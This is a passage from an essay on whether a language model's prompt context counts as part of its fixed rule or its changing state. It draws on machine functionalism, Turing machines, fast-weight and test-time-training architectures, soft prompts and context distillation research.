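Chen and colleagues instead give the layer a bias matrix, a new set of weights that it adds to the sum of key-value products. Setting this bias to S makes the layer behave as if the context were there, for every query and every later prompt. The conversion extends to deep networks because the context's keys and values at each layer don't depend on what the user types next, so each layer needs only one bias. It also covers *linearised* attention, which replaces the softmax with a product of features of the query and key, although this usually needs a second bias for the sum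 that normalises the shares. The conversion is simplest in models that encode the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, because removing the context moves every later token to an earlier position.

In tests, the converted models' outputs differed from those of the prompted models only by rounding errors, with relative errors between about 3 and 43 parts in ten million. Chen and colleagues also trained a 12-layer linear transformer on sequences in which certain letters were always followed by a particular letter, which was chosen afresh for each sequence. The model predicted these pairings correctly 99.95% of the time with a prompt that showed them, 2.23% without the prompt, and 99.95% with the prompt converted into biases.

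Softmax attention doesn't allow this, because the query and the key interact inside an exponential and no fixed-size matrix can replace the sum over tokens. Chen and colleagues tried an approximation on GPT-2. Leaving out the prompt changed the model's outputs by 16.56%, and adding the biases reduced the difference to 9.17%. When the prompt was about Bill Gates's birthplace, the converted model completed "He is the CEO of" with Microsoft, while the original model without the prompt named a cryptocurrency exchange. The approximation preserved some of the context, but they concede that it may not be good enough for real use.

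Dherin and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint to this work because it shows that the feed-forward weights of a standard transformer can absorb a context exactly, even if its attention weights can't. But each of their patches holds for only one query, while Chen and colleagues require one change of weights that holds for all later inputs. The feed-forward weights can't meet that requirement either, as the three queries showed.

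The exact conversion requires adding biases to the model to hold S. These come to about 1% of the model's weights, and deleting them restores the original model. Chen and colleagues point out that a linear transformer can also run as a recurrent network, which keeps a running sum of key-value products and updates it with each token. Setting the bias to S is the same as starting this network with the sum it would have reached after reading the prompt, so the same numbers can be described as either weights or state.

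## Whether the line between fixed rule and changing state survives

If the same numbers can serve either as weights or as a running state, dividing a language model into a fixed rule and a changing state may seem to be only a way of talking. An argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. While a model reads a context, it fits an inner model to the examples.
2. The inner model fixes how the model maps later inputs to outputs.
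3. Whatever fixes that mapping belongs to the transition function.
4. So the context changes the transition function.

Two short prompts make this look plausible. Given the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a good model answers the query 4 with 8. Given 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, it answers the same query with 12. Someone who saw only the queries and answers might think they came from two machines with different tables.

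### Whether there is an inner model at all

The evidence that a network fits an inner model to its context is strong for a single linear attention layer, weaker for deeper regression networks, and missing for models trained on text. If a language model mostly recognises tasks from its training, ten examples in a prompt serve more to select one of those tasks than as data for fitting a new model.

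A defender of the argument can avoid this difficulty by claiming that the context need only change the model's answers to later queries, by any mechanism. Nobody would dispute that it does, and the weight-patch identity even expresses each such effect as a change of weights, though a different one for each query. But the same is true of every device with a memory: earlier inputs can change its later answers. If the argument relies on this weaker claim, it no longer depends on learning, only on the premise that whatever fixes the mapping belongs to the transition function.

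The claim that the inner model fixes the mapping also needs qualifying. An inner weight gives an answer only because the transformer's own weights combine it with the query. And it fixes the answers only until the next example arrives. Suppose the network fits y = wx by least squares, which for this simple model means

$$w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2}$$

The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) give w = 10/5 = 2, so the prediction for a query of 5 is 10. If the user then adds the pair (3, 3), w falls to 19/14, or about 1.36, and the prediction falls to 6.8. The new pair changes the value of w but not the formula for it. The transition function of the whole model already specifies what happens after every possible context, including one with a third pair that doesn't fit the pattern.

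### A coin does not rewrite the machine

The premise about the transition function implies something false about the vending machine described earlier. The number of quarters received since the last sale determines how the machine maps the next quarter to an output. If that made the number part of the transition function, every customer would change the machine's table by putting in a coin. But the table already has a row for each number, and the rows stay the same when a coin goes in.

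Block describes an even simpler machine, with two states and one possible input, a "1". In S1, it responds with "Odd" and moves to S2. In S2, it responds with "Even" and moves back to S1. Block points out that being in S1 consists only of these relations to inputs, outputs and the other state. So states fix the response to later inputs, and if a state made no difference to any later response, we could delete it from the table without loss. The premise would therefore make every state of every machine part of its rule, and no machine would have a changing state.

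The argument uses the word "mapping" for two different functions. The transition function δ takes a state and an input:

$$\delta(\text{state}, \text{input}) = (\text{output}, \text{next state})$$

If we fill in the state in δ, we get a function of the input alone, and this smaller function changes whenever the state changes. A context and a coin both change the smaller function, but it doesn't follow that either changes δ.

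A state can fix the mapping for *all* later inputs. When the vending machine sells its last can, it shuts down and no later quarter gets any response, but being out of drinks is still a state in the table. So counting only what fixes the mapping for all later inputs doesn't repair the premise. The examples in a prompt are less permanent than the machine being out of drinks, since the user can delete them.

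### Where to divide the function

This answer assumes we know which part of a language model corresponds to the vending machine's table. We wrote the model as F(weights, context, query), and fixing any of these arguments turns F into a function of the others. The accompanying table shows some of the possible divisions between fixed rule and changing state.

| What stays fixed | What changes | What this describes |
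|---|---|---|
| The network's design and the training procedure | The weights | A training run |
| The design and the weights | The context | A model in use |
| The design, the weights and the opening of the context | Later tokens | A conversation after a shared prompt |

During training, the weights are the state, each batch of data is an input, and gradient descent is the fixed rule that maps the old weights to the new ones. After the model's release, the same weights become the fixed rule.

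Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, built this freedom into machine functionalism, the theory that mental states are states of a machine table. He defines a *Description* of a system as a true statement that it has certain distinct states and that a given table gives the probability of each one leading to the others and to particular outputs, for every combination of inputs. The table is the system's *Functional Organization* and its present state is its *Total State*, both relative to that Description. Putnam adds this qualification because one physical system can realise many such automata at once. On his definitions, a context belongs to the rule or to the state only relative to a chosen Description.

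He also thinks that any creature that can feel pain probably needs something like an inductive logic, so that it can learn from experience. The creature's machine table stays the same while it learns, so everything it learns must go into its state. If we treat a language model and its training procedure together as one such machine, even fine-tuning only changes the state. Machine functionalism therefore gives no special support to treating the weights as the rule.

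What counts as an input also depends on the division. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, describe a register that holds two bits. Each new bit enters on the left and pushes the others to the right, so the state 10 becomes 01 when a 0 arrives. A context window of two tokens works in much the same way. The whole register is a machine with four states, but its right half is also a machine, with two states, and takes the state of the left half as its input.

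The choice of division is not completely free. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* discusses an argument in which Putnam divides seven minutes of a rock's existence into stages and defines states from them so that the rock "obeys" a given table. The paper argues that a system implements an automaton only if the causal relations among its physical states mirror the formal relations in the table. The rock fails this test because the stages record only what happened, not what would have happened after a different input. The divisions of F pass because a different token would have led the model to a different context, as each division's table requires.

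The two tables differ in how much they cover, however. The table with the doubling examples built into the rule is correct only while those examples stay in the context. If the user deletes them, that table gives the wrong next answer, while the table for the weights alone still gives the right one. This is a good reason to count the context as state. But a program that runs one set of weights can usually load another, so the same reasoning would make the weights state as well and leave only the program as the rule. Wider coverage alone therefore doesn't settle where to draw the line between rule and state.

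### A rule on a tape

Computer scientists have long studied a machine whose state contains another machine's rule. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes machines with a finite number of internal conditions, called m-configurations, and a tape divided into squares. At each step, the m-configuration and the symbol on one square determine what the machine writes or erases, which way it moves, and its next m-configuration.

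Modern accounts, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, call the m-configurations "states". But the tape also changes and affects what the machine does next, so the machine's full state is what Turing calls its *complete configuration*: the m-configuration, everything on the tape, and the position of the square the machine is reading.

How much of this state lies inside the machine is partly a matter of design. Turing gives two tables for printing 0 and 1 in alternation. The longer one has four m-configurations and only ever meets blank squares, so the m-configuration has to keep track of which digit comes next. The shorter one has a single m-configuration. After the first digit, the machine looks at what it has just printed, moves two squares to the right and prints the other digit. The tape now does what the m-configurations did before. (The shorter table allows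 several moves in one step, which Turing's basic definition doesn't.)

To put a whole table on a tape, Turing turns it into a string of letters. He writes the first m-configuration as DA, the second as DAA and so on, a blank as D, and the digit 0 as DC. Take the instruction "in the first m-configuration, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to the second m-configuration". It becomes

DADDCRDAA

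A *universal machine* that starts with such a string on its tape computes the same digits as the machine the string describes. Turing arrives at this idea by imagining a machine that contains another machine's rules, then treating those rules as "capable of being taken out and exchanged for others".

The string on the tape fixes the sequence of digits that the universal machine prints, so by the argument's third premise it would belong to the machine's transition function. But the universal machine has the same table for every string. If each new string gave it a new table, there would be a different machine for every tape, and Turing could not have claimed that a *single* machine computes every computable sequence. It makes more sense to recognise two rules. The universal machine's own table governs how it reads and changes the tape, and the table on the tape determines which digits it prints.

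An idealised transformer can take a complete rule from its prompt without any change to its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a suitable transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine while generating t intermediate tokens. If the Turing machine is a universal one, a single set of weights can run any program that the prompt contains. The transformer is idealised because the precision of its numbers can grow slowly with the length of the run, which doesn't happen in real models.

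A defender of the argument can build on the fact that a model given the rule "Multiply the number by 3" only has to follow it, whereas a model given the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 has to find the rule.

### When a state changes in response to error

A count of coins goes up by one with every quarter, whatever the machine did before. An inner model that learns by gradient descent, one example at a time, changes its weight in proportion to its error:

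$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - wx)\,x$$

Suppose w is 1 and η is 0.1. The pair (2, 2) leaves w unchanged because the prediction was already right. The pair (2, 4) would raise w from 1 to 1.4, and the pair (2, 6), where the error is twice as large, would raise it from 1 to 1.8. With a suitable step size, these changes make later errors smaller, and the updated w also applies to queries that weren't among the examples. According to the defender, w is therefore quite unlike a count of coins, and we should treat it as part of the rule because a learning rule has adjusted it to the task, as training adjusts a network's weights.

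A quantity can change in response to error and still be part of a system's state rather than its rule. One common kind of cruise control keeps a running total of the difference between the chosen speed and the car's speed, and opens the throttle further as the total grows. When a hill slows the car, the total rises until the car is back at the chosen speed. Engineers treat this total as part of the controller's state.

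The comparison is a little unfair to the defender, though, because the running total only adds an amount to the throttle, while w determines the answer to every possible query. The defender is right that y = wx is a rule, and that a network that fits w to the examples has learned it. It is a second rule nested inside the first, like the table on a universal machine's tape.

But the nested rule doesn't replace or alter the rule that produced it. The transformer's weights contain the step size, the starting point and the procedure for changing w, and the examples don't change any of these. This is why the trained layer of von Oswald and colleagues did worse on larger inputs, even though the examples in every prompt contained enough information to work out a better step size.

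A more capable network might choose its step size from the prompt, as second-order methods in effect do. The step size would then be part of the state, and the weights would contain the rule for choosing it. One can add more such levels, but there is always an outermost rule, which covers the model's response to every possible context. No context can change that rule, because the rule already includes whatever that context makes the model do.

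The defender's point also depends on the network having an inner model that responds to errors, so the case for a nested rule is good for small regression networks but uncertain for ordinary language models.

### Five ways to draw the line

Since F allows several divisions, anyone who wants to draw a line between rule and state needs a reason for drawing it in one place. Five questions could provide one:

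- Does it vary during a run?
- What writes it?
- Does it survive a reset?
- Do all conversations share it?
- Is it the same for every query?

All the answers support calling a released model's weights the rule and the text a user types into its context the state, which is why people find the distinction so natural.

Whether something changes during a run is the criterion closest to what the words "rule" and "state" mean. Surviving a reset and being common to all conversations are not enough to make something part of the rule. The number of cans in a vending machine outlasts each customer and is common to all of them, but it belongs to the state because it changes as the machine runs.

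If a rule must be the same for every query, then a weight patch that has to be replaced for each new query is not a rule. This excludes most weight patches.

Asking what wrote something is a less helpful way to tell a rule from state, because it concerns how the thing came about and not what it does now. People usually write prompts and training usually sets weights, but software can also search for an effective prompt, and people can set weights by hand. Von Oswald and colleagues chose weights by hand for a single linear attention layer, and training produced almost the same ones. It would be odd to say that only one of these two layers contains a rule because a person wrote one of them.

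### Two complaint sorters

The criteria give different results in the following case. Suppose the company from the first section, which wanted to sort complaints by department, builds two products. In the *prompted sorter*, software puts the same ten sorted complaints at the start of every conversation, where users can neither see nor remove them. For the *trained sorter*, the company fine-tunes the model so that it needs no examples. Suppose also that both products give the same next-token probabilities in every possible conversation with a user.

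Identical behaviour is a demanding condition. If a user can get the prompted sorter to recite its ten complaints, the trained sorter must recite them too, although its context doesn't contain them. Conversations also have to be short enough that the ten complaints never drop out of the prompted sorter's context window. And a single set of fine-tuned weights has to replace the prompt for every query. The exact conversion by Chen and colleagues achieves this for linear attention, but the fixed patches for softmax attention only approximate it.

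| | Examples from one user | The hidden prompt | The fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies during a run | Yes | No | No |
| What writes it | The user | The company | A training procedure |
| Survives the end of a conversation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Common to all conversations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same for every query | Only while the user leaves the examples alone | Yes | Yes |

The hidden prompt belongs with the fine-tuned weights on every criterion except what writes it. For these two products, the line between fixed rule and changing state therefore survives, but it runs through the context, between the ten permanent complaints and the messages that follow, instead of between the weights and the context.

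Which sorter keeps its skill after a reset depends on what is reset. Clearing every token, including the hidden ones, turns the prompted sorter back into a general-purpose model, but the trained sorter still sorts complaints. If the original weights are reloaded instead, the trained sorter loses its skill and the prompted sorter keeps working.

These possibilities show a real difference between the two products, even though no user could detect it. The network inside the prompted sorter can respond to contexts without the ten complaints, but the product never gives it such a context. Whether those contexts count as states of the prompted sorter depends on what we include in the machine. They count if the machine is the network alone, but not if it also includes the software that adds the complaints, because then it can never reach them.

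### Where functionalists disagree

Functionalists believe that mental states depend on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. But they disagree about how much detail the organisation includes, so they can disagree about whether the two sorters have the same mental states, if the sorters have any.

In Block's *Troubles with Functionalism*, the simplest version of functionalism is Putnam's, with inputs and outputs described in non-mental terms. If we take the state to be the conversation with the user so far, the two sorters have the same table and therefore share a Description. They don't share every Description, since one could also describe the prompted sorter with the ten complaints among its tokens. But Putnam's hypothesis requires only that a creature capable of pain have at least one Description of the right kind, so a theory of this form would treat the two sorters alike.

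That fits Putnam's reasons for proposing it. He thought it overwhelmingly probable that a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry while their brains are in different physical and chemical states. The difference between storing the same ten complaints as tokens and storing them as weights seems to be of this sort.

*No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2021) discusses a similar pair, two recurrent networks that have different weights and different numbers of hidden neurons but always produce the same outputs. Its *Level 1* description contains only abstract states and the transitions between them, while its *Level 2* description also specifies how the parts of the system encode each state. A Level-1 functionalist would say that the two networks are in the same functional state whenever their hidden states play the same role. A theory that took the number of hidden neurons into account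 could distinguish them.

Ganesh uses this to defend functionalist theories of consciousness against an argument by Kleiner and Hoel. They claim that if a system's internal workings can be changed without changing its reports, theories that base their predictions on the internal workings will contradict the reports. Ganesh replies that a Level-1 theory makes the same prediction before and after such a change, so the contradiction does not arise.

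His reply assumes that two systems with the same behaviour have states that match one to one, but they don't always. Suppose we add a third state to Block's machine, so that a "1" in S2 leads to S3 instead of S1, and S3 responds to a "1" as S1 does. The machine still alternates between "Odd" and "Even", but now it has three states. These match the original two only if we count states as the same whenever they would lead to the same outputs after every sequence of inputs. A functionalist who cares about the number of states could reject that way of counting. The two sorters don't raise this problem, because each conversation with one has an exact counterpart with the other.

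Even a one-to-one match doesn't convince everyone that two systems are equivalent. Hanson and Walker construct pairs of systems whose states and transitions match perfectly, though one system contains feedback and the other doesn't. Integrated Information Theory, which bases consciousness on a system's causal structure, can count the first as conscious but not the second. Hanson and Walker consider this a fault in the theory, because the two systems differ only in the binary labels that represent their states. Supporters of the theory believe that the causal structure is what matters. Anyone who agrees with them can also distinguish the two sorters, because only the prompted sorter has the keys and values of ten complaints to attend to at every step.

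*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) arranges theories of consciousness by the level of description that is critical according to each: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, or the organism together with its environment. The two sorters behave the same way but probably differ in causal structure. It is less clear whether they differ in computation. Comparing a new complaint with ten old ones is a different procedure from classifying it directly, but we would have to examine the networks to find out whether they work in these two ways.

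The choice of level can make a large difference. In illustrative calculations by Chandaria and colleagues, the probability that current language models have the capacity for consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how the calculation weighted the levels and interpreted the evidence. (They warn that this range shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions, and is not an estimate from data.)

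They also report that David Chalmers distinguished in 2026 between several things a user of a language model might be talking to: the model itself, a particular copy running on hardware, a "thread" tied to the memory and context of one conversation, or a "virtual instance" that can persist across conversations. If the user is talking to the model, the ten complaints are an input that arrives repeatedly. If the user is talking to a thread, the complaints are present throughout and never change, so by the criterion of variation they are as much a part of the thread's rule as the weights are. The same would be true of ten examples that an ordinary user pastes in at the start of a conversation and leaves unchanged.

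## Memories that are written while the model runs

An ordinary transformer doesn't change its weights while it processes text, so we at least know where they are. Other networks update a matrix of weights with every token, and some keep trained numbers where a prompt would normally go. The five questions we asked about the two complaint sorters also apply to each of these designs.

### A matrix that every token rewrites

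In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber described pairs of networks in which one network changes the weights of the other as input arrives. Training sets the first network's *slow weights*, which then stay fixed. The second network's *fast weights* depend on the input so far and act as a short-term memory. (The name is unfortunate here. On the definition used so far, numbers that change while a model runs belong to its state.)

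Linear attention works in the same way, apart from a normalisation step in some versions, as Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*. For each token, the slow weights produce a key k, a value v and a query vector q, and the layer computes

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{output} = W_t\,q_t$$

This matrix is the running sum that Chen and colleagues turned into a bias.

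Adding is a crude way to store things. Suppose a text says that a meeting is at 2 o'clock and later moves it to 4, and the layer stores both times under the same key, the number 1. The memory then holds 2 + 4 = 6, a time that the text never mentioned. Schlag and colleagues replaced the addition with the *delta rule*, which looks up what the memory already holds under the key and writes only a share β of the difference:

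$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

With β = 1, the memory goes from 2 to 4. If the second sentence had only repeated that the meeting was at 2, the difference would have been zero and the memory would not have changed, whereas plain addition would have doubled it. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) also describes this advantage.

Now take the error that the memory makes when it recalls a value from its key, and work out the slope:

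$$\ell(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left|Wk - v\right|^2, \qquad \nabla \ell(W) = (Wk - v)\,k^{\top}, \qquad W - \beta\,\nabla\ell(W) = W + \beta\,(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}$$

The last expression is the delta rule, so each token causes exactly one step of gradient descent, with step size β. This follows directly from the layer's design, which includes the subtraction that computes the error. Dai and colleagues' account of GPT models, by contrast, requires showing that the values behave like errors.

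The design guarantees gradient descent on recall, which may not be the task in the prompt. The two tasks are the same if the keys are the inputs of the examples and the values are their targets. In that case, the pairs (1, 2) and (1, 4) with β = ½ move the memory to 1 and then to 2.5, just as they moved the inner model that learned from one example at a time. But the slow weights produce the keys and values, so the ones they produce for ordinary text depend on training.

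The delta rule also can't prevent different memories from interfering. Suppose it stores the value 1 under the key (1, 0) and then, still with β = 1, the value 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8). It now recalls the second value exactly, but it recalls the first as 1.84 because the keys overlap. If each key has d numbers, at most d keys can all be perpendicular to one another, so as the text gets longer, a fixed-size matrix can no longer store every memory without interference.

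### Layers that train as they read

A memory doesn't have to be a single matrix. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, let it be any small model f with weights W, such as a two-layer neural network, and update it by gradient descent on

$$\ell(W; x_t) = \left|f(\theta_K x_t;\, W) - \theta_V x_t\right|^2$$

Here x_t is the token's vector, and the matrices θ_K and θ_V turn it into a key and a value. These matrices, the starting point W₀ (which is the same for every text), and the numbers that determine each token's step size are all slow weights. The researchers write that "W is merely a hidden state, not a parameter", which agrees with the terminology here.

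Sun and colleagues prove that linear attention is the special case where f is linear, W₀ is zero, and every gradient is calculated at W₀. Linear attention therefore learns from each token as if that token were the first, which is why it gave the meeting time as 6 o'clock. In a model with 125 million weights and texts of 2,048 tokens, they recalculated the gradients every 16 tokens. This lowered perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any single change they tried.

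Ordinary softmax attention is another special case, in which the learner keeps all its training data in the key-value cache and compares each new query with it. A transformer and a test-time-trained network can thus both be said to remember a context, though the transformer keeps the data while the other network trains on them and discards them. This affects what counts as the state. As long as the tokens are still available, fast weights, like a transformer's cache, contain no information beyond what is in the trained weights and the tokens. But these designs are meant to work without the old tokens, and once those are gone, the fast-weight matrix may hold the only record of them.

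Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine such a memory with attention over a limited window. Besides a gradient step of size η, their update has momentum, which carries a share μ of the previous change forward, and a forgetting rate α:

$$\text{new memory} = (1 - \alpha) \times \text{old memory} + \text{change}, \qquad \text{change} = \mu \times \text{previous change} - \eta \times \text{gradient}$$

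Behrouz and colleagues treat the gradient as a measure of surprise, so unexpected tokens change the memory most. An α close to 1 erases nearly all of the memory. Because α depends on the incoming token, a change of topic can trigger a reset that no user or engineer asked for. They report that the design can handle more than two million tokens in tests of finding a detail in a text. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the results were hard to reproduce because *Titans* came without code and left some choices open.

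Later designs make the boundary between the trained and the temporary part explicit. *ParaTTT* (2026) splits each matrix of the memory into two terms:

$$W_t = W_0 + \Delta W_t$$

Training sets W₀, while ΔW starts at zero for every new text. Forgetting shrinks only ΔW and so returns the layer to its trained weights, whereas in Titans it shrinks the starting weights as well. Each entry in the matrix is therefore the sum of a number that belongs to the rule and one that belongs to the state. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) gathers everything that changes, including fast weights, the optimizer's running averages and the attention cache, into one state S, and writes the whole model as

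$$S_c = f_\theta(S_{c-1}, C_c)$$

where C_c is the next chunk of text and θ the slow weights. This is the next-state half of a machine table, with θ as the fixed rule.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes the design closest to an ordinary language model. It updates the normal feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network and has no separate memory module. Attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every thousand tokens or so, the model takes a gradient step on the loss from predicting those tokens. Each updated block also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training. When the model writes a long answer, it trains on its own output as soon as there is enough to fill a batch.

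Tandon and colleagues prepare the model for these updates by training its starting weights to give a low loss *after* them. In a toy transformer without attention, gradient steps alone helped only slightly, but with this preparation the model did almost as well as one with full attention. At three billion weights, the full design kept pace with ordinary attention up to 128,000 tokens, while Gated DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule with forgetting, did not.

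### Whether the memory has to remember

Even when a model is built to run gradient descent, it is not obvious what the gradient steps achieve. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, studied layers that learn to recall values from keys. They reversed the sign of every update, so that the layers performed gradient ascent and made the recall loss worse, and retrained the models from scratch. A language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Replacing the query with the key, which should prevent the layers from looking anything up, gave 16.18. In models trained in the normal way, extra gradient steps on each chunk lowered the recall loss but made the predictions worse.

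The result for gradient ascent is less strange given that the inner loss in that language model is a dot product, so reversing the updates has the same effect as reversing the sign of every value. Training chooses the values, so a retrained model can learn the opposite ones. This would not work with the squared error of the delta rule, because ascent would also reverse the sign of the recalled value Wk. Each update would then increase the error, and no choice of values could undo that. The result for extra gradient steps is also weaker evidence, because the models had been trained to use a fixed number of steps.

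The result of the test with the queries is harder to dismiss. Tandon and colleagues made a similar change to a layer of this kind, and it also barely raised the loss (from 2.818 to 2.819). The layers may therefore not store and look up facts as their designers intended. Liu and colleagues also prove that many of them can be rewritten as a form of linear attention, and conclude that they mix features instead of memorising. But when the loss is a squared error, the "values" in the rewritten form are the recall errors. As with the dual form of attention, the two forms describe the same arithmetic, so the layers still take gradient steps.

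### Trained vectors in place of a prompt

A *soft prompt* is a short list of vectors that sits in the context but is trained like weights. The software puts these vectors in front of the vectors for the user's tokens. Gradient descent has already adjusted them to suit a task, while the rest of the model stayed frozen. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) calls them virtual tokens. They can start as the vectors of real words, but after training they need not correspond to any word in the vocabulary. The persistent memory in Titans is also a soft prompt, so that model has trained vectors in its context as well as a temporary memory in its weights.

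Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained prefixes that later tokens can attend to as if they were part of the text. Training 0.1% as many parameters as the model has worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model when they used the full data, and better when data were scarce. Training sets the prefix's keys and values directly, so the network doesn't calculate them from tokens, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) explains. We therefore can't rebuild a cache with such a prefix from the weights and the tokens, unless we count the prefix among the weights. I think we should, because it differs from them only in its position.

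### Contexts that move into the weights

Traffic also goes the other way. *Context distillation* trains a model without a prompt to act as it would with one. If the original weights are w, it looks for new weights w′ such that

$$F(w',\ \text{no context},\ \text{query}) \approx F(w,\ \text{context},\ \text{query})$$

for a large sample of queries. This is Shen and colleagues' condition for equivalence, turned from a test into a training target. The static patches of Mazzawi and colleagues have a similar aim but match activations inside the network. In the version in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes its own answers without the context, and training then moves its token probabilities towards those of a teacher that can see the context.

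Distillation can train a model on more examples than fit in its context window. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) reports that results on translating questions into database queries kept improving as the number of distilled examples passed that limit. With eight examples, distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples by 9%.

It also differs from training a model on the text of its prompt. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, compared the two using a model with eight billion weights and hidden rules about sets of three whole numbers. After 20 passes over a sentence that stated the rule, the model could recite it perfectly but scored 0.50, or chance level, when judging new cases. Distillation from the judgments the model made with the rule in its prompt gave a score of 0.83, against 0.84 for the prompt itself. So a model can learn to reproduce a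 sentence from its weights without the sentence having the effect it has in the context.

Distillation requires a new training run for each context. To avoid this, some researchers train a second network, a *hypernetwork*, to generate the weight change in one step. The change is usually a *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to one of the model's weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), the language model first processes a document in an ordinary forward pass. The hypernetwork then turns the resulting activations into an adapter for each layer, as *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes. With the adapters loaded, the frozen model answers questions as if the document were in its context. *Encode Once, Answer Many*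 (2026) uses a single network to generate the adapters for all layers together.

These adapters change the weights, but no gradient step on the document produced them. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Merger* that fine-tuned adapters for different documents are nearly perpendicular to one another, while generated adapters have much more in common and concentrate their effect in fewer directions. The two methods can therefore change a model's weights in quite different ways, even if both let it answer questions about the documents.

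### The five questions applied

| | Varies during a run | What writes it | Survives the end of a conversation | Common to all conversations | Same for every query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-weight matrix | Yes | A fixed update rule, at each token | No | No | Until the next token |
| Change in a layer trained at test time | Yes | Gradient steps on the text | No | No | Until the next step |
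| Starting point of that layer | No | Training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soft prompt or prefix | No | Training | Yes | Yes, for its task | Yes |
| Distilled context | No | Training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generated adapter | Not once loaded | A hypernetwork | If the software keeps it | If the software always loads it | Yes |

Where numbers are stored is a poor guide to whether they count as weights or state. The fast-weight matrix multiplies vectors as a weight matrix does, but by every other criterion it is state. A soft prompt is in the context but is as fixed as any weight. Whether gradient descent wrote the numbers is also a poor guide, because it writes both soft prompts and the temporary memory in Titans.

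Whether a memory counts as state or as part of the rule sometimes depends on how people use the design. In *MoNe* (2026), a model updates its memory while it reads a long text, then answers questions with the memory fixed. The memory is state during the reading and effectively part of the rule during the questions. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's adapter repeatedly in response to a supervisor's comments, so the adapter varies during the run.

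*ATLAS* (2025) describes these updates as memorization at test time rather than training, because typically nothing the model has learned carries over to a new context once its memory is cleared. But software clears the memory, and it could instead save the memory after each conversation and load it for the next user. The update rule would be the same. The memory would then be lasting and shared between users, but it would still be state, like a vending machine's stock of cans.

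### Gradient steps on an ordinary model

Saka's main experiment turned part of the fixed rule of existing language models into state by making one matrix changeable in each feed-forward layer of the last quarter of the network. The method, known as dynamic evaluation, is older than the models. The model read a document in chunks of 128 tokens, with the previous 2,048 tokens as context. It predicted each chunk before a single gradient step on that chunk's loss changed the weights, so every score is for text that the model had not yet trained on. The weights returned to their original values before each new document. Unlike Tandon and colleagues' models, these had not been trained for such updates.

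Saka tested three kinds of model. Some use softmax attention to predict the next token. Hybrid models replace softmax attention with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four blocks, so they already have a fast-weight memory. Diffusion models fill in masked tokens. The table shows how much the updates lowered the loss on books. Some settings, such as the chunk size, differed for the diffusion models.

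| Model | Type | Books | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Softmax attention | 98 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Softmax attention | 20 | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Softmax attention | 20 | 5% |
| Nemotron-Diffusion-8B | Diffusion | 10 | 8% |
| DiffusionGemma-26B | Diffusion | 10 | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid | 20 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid | 10 | 0.8% |

Extending Qwen3-1.7B's window from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens barely changed its loss (from 3.093 to 3.091), while the gradient updates reduced it to 2.922. Outperforming the longer window is a weak test, since this small model evidently got almost nothing from the rest of the book. The gain also appeared within the first tenth of a book, when most of the earlier text was still in the window, so the updates must have done something other than replace lost text. Saka thinks they adjusted the model to the book's vocabulary and style. Some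 of the gain might come from adjusting to books in general, which could be measured by testing weights adapted to one book on another.

The updated weights did not help the models find information. On RULER, a test of retrieving details from long texts, Qwen3-4B scored 84% with a whole 4,000-token document in context and 32% with only the last 2,000 tokens. With those same 2,000 tokens after gradient steps on the whole document, it scored 31%. Saka reports the same failure on eight benchmarks, but in two of them, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the passages stayed in the context, so there was no lost information to recover. The larger of the two models tested was also a hybrid, and the updates had little effect on it in general. The most convincing results are those of Qwen3-4B on RULER and on BABILong, a similar test.

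Repetition can force a fact into the weights. After 20 passes over a single statement, Qwen3-4B completed it correctly every time but answered a rephrased question only half the time. After 30 such facts in a row, its score on school mathematics fell from 86.5% to 48.5%, partly because it stopped marking its final answers in the required way.

Saka's explanation is that the hybrids' recurrent state already does the adaptation. The delta rule takes a gradient step at every token, so one more step near the output would add little. Some of the results fit this. Judging by the reported percentages, the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B starts with a loss of roughly 2.4, compared with 2.8 for Qwen3-4B, as expected if it adapts better on its own. Distilling a rule into the hybrids' weights also worked as well as it did for softmax models, so the hybrids aren't just hard to change.

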